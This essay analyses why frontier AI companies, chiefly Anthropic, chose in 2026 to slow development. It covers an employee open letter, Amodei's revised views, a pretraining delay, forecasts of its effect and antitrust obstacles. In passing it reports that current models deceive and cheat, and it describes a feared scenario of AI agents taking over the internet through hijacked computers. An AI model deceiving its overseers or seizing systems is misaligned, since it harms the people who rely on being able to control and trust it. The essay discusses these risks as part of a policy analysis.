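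The letter's public list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that there were 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, even though some of their leaders had signed.

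Employees and executives were jointly asking the US government for help, so the letter is weak evidence that staff forced reluctant executives to act. It also did not ask any company to slow down yet. Mowshowitz stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, while strongly supporting the request. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

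The researcher and the product head at the imagined release meeting could both sign the letter. Signing would commit them to even less than a conditional commitment would, because the letter names neither the condition for slowing down nor the measure to take. They would still have to settle who decides when to slow progress, by how much, and on what evidence. But if the tools let companies verify that their rivals had slowed down too, a chief executive would find it harder to reject a delay on the grounds that only careful companies would observe it.

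### How Amodei changed his mind

In September, Amodei explained why he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now. His question had always been what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were barely capable of deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Using them to study how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show these behaviors, so researchers can study them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

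Two developments had changed his view of the pace. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach had also persuaded him that a group of more capable AI agents with similar faults could do enormous damage. He feared that within six to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

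This is an unusually clear record of a leader revising a risk timeline, but Amodei had already expected powerful AI soon for some time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that he and Anthropic had predicted it by early 2027, a forecast the post gives only about a 6% chance. He revised his estimate of when one particular harm could happen, rather than that date, and he also changed his belief about what a delay would achieve. Koçak and colleagues would class the second as a causal belief, and it matters here because someone who thinks extra time would be wasted has no reason to slow down, however near the danger is.

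The breach can't be the whole explanation, because seven weeks earlier Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause. It also disclosed then that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Another June essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei was already worried that the people meant to govern AI couldn't keep up with it, and the breach gave him a concrete example of what could go wrong.

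His account of 2023 applies better to safety research than to security. Researchers may have had little to learn from the weaker models, but engineers could have used the time to secure model weights, which takes years and doesn't depend on observing a deceptive model. When Anthropic did delay training in November, it gave improving that security as one of its two main reasons.

Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and the White House objected, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Members of Congress, however, were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*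 (2026), state lawmakers called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

### What Anthropic did in November

Eleven weeks after that essay, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. He still considered stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but thought companies should slow down enough to build AI safely. The table gives the main steps and their limits, and also draws on *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

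| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, or longer if safety progress is too slow | Smaller-scale research continues |
| Move more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier | The people who stay continue to work on capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones | An experiment, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for legislation |
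| Pause general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Existing models remain on sale |

Anthropic delayed training because it decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No safety or security incident prompted the delay, according to the passage, which does not mention a capability threshold.

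Anthropic may have been close to a threshold in its policy, though. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling in the speed of AI progress, if automated research plausibly contributed. METR's measure was narrower than the policy's, so its estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but the company's leaders had reason to expect that it soon would.

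Amodei's change of mind, which he had put in writing before the company acted, best explains the November decision. But pressure from staff or politicians may have helped to change his mind. Coxon had resigned four days before the September essay, and by November many employees were worried about unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned a training delay to the journalist who reported those worries, so the article probably didn't cause the decision, but the worries might have. Separating these influences would require records of what Amodei and his colleagues thought at each stage.

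### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because, by his account, the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, and 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers.

By contrast, a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

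Amodei compared the delay to one training run with the gaps between competitors. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive if Anthropic postponed the run but continued its other research. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, then apply them when the run begins. Losing two and a half days out of 42 is equivalent to research continuing at about 94% of its usual pace. A company that delays a run can therefore lose much of its lead while barely postponing the arrival of dangerous AI.

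Some of the disagreement is real. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all", while the AI Futures Project's estimate implies that continuing research makes up nearly all of it, at least for dangerous capabilities. How much is made up depends on how much progress comes from large training runs rather than smaller experiments, which Anthropic's internal records could help establish.

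The 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay, even though it looks smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model and the delays add up, whereas Anthropic postponed pretraining only once. The AI Futures Project predicts that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. If companies applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every small improvement from January 2027, the first milestone would come about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait also partly addresses a gap left by the Mythos restriction, which had kept the model from the public but not from the company's researchers.

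These estimates leave out what staff do with the time. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety, they do as much work as one person would in more than 11 years. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 security flaws it had found in its own systems and built tightly controlled computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. The number of flaws alone is a poor measure of progress, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. But if the work prevents the theft of the next model's weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone the arrival of dangerous AI.

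The six-week delay is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. It would prefer that companies pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Both think AI is dangerous and want more time, but they disagree about how long the safeguards will take to develop.

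Outsiders also can't tell how far Anthropic departed from its plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a public but fake pause would provoke someone to blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could help by comparing how the company originally planned to use its computers with how it used them.

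*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) faults the strategy behind these measures. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's own safety practices badly inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's account a company can set an example without leading.

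Mowshowitz also says that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks "very small". Their disagreement depends mainly on whether this is true. A leading company such as Anthropic might reduce the danger by spreading good practice, even while speeding up the field, but only if careful engineering can make powerful AI safe.

### Why agreement may not be enough

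Suppose that everyone at two rival companies agrees that AI is advancing too fast. Each company believes that slowing down would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which it values at $10 billion. It also expects to lose $15 billion if it falls behind and to gain $15 billion if it gets ahead. A company that slowed down alone would be $5 billion worse off, so neither does. If both slowed down, each would gain $20 billion in safety and lose no ground, but either could then be $5 billion better off by speeding up again. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the companies' position. Persuading more staff that AI is dangerous would end it only if they came to value the reduction in risk more highly.

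If getting ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth only $8 billion, neither company would gain by breaking the agreement. Each would need only good evidence that the other was keeping to it, which embedded evaluators might provide. With the original numbers, someone must also penalise a company that cheats. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

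OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some work by weeks without waiting for the other, which shows that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. These cases don't show whether either would accept a delay of a year. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation it wants. Stephen Downes quotes this statement in his commentary on Amodei's September essay.

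Investors can also make it harder for a company to be cautious. Axios reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, though another found the company's warnings credible. Karpf remarked in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the training delay 11 days later.

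Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company, and some may have liked it. But Anthropic also published prominent research on encryption at about the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. It is even weaker evidence of how they would react to a pause long enough to cost a year's sales.

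Even if leaders and investors at every company wanted to slow down, the companies could not simply agree to do so, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Such agreements can leave customers with less choice and higher prices. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. A company may generally postpone its own model for its own reasons, but it takes a legal risk if it and a rival promise each other to delay.

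In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the subscribers alleged the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements don't prove a deal, since rivals can reach the same view separately after the same incident. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing release dates with competitors, or even from praising a rival's pause.

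Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. They could both be right, because sharing a method for monitoring models carries much less legal risk than sharing a release schedule. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question it posed opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

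OpenAI has also proposed that companies limit their pace together. When it announced the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for "tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries", according to Forlini. A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another.

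People who favour a shared limit disagree about what it should restrict. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could check a cap by measuring computer use, without judging whether a company's safeguards were good enough, but the cap would also slow research that posed little danger. Under Amodei's rule, safer companies could move faster, but officials would have to decide the questions that staff dispute at a release meeting, which are whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards will work.
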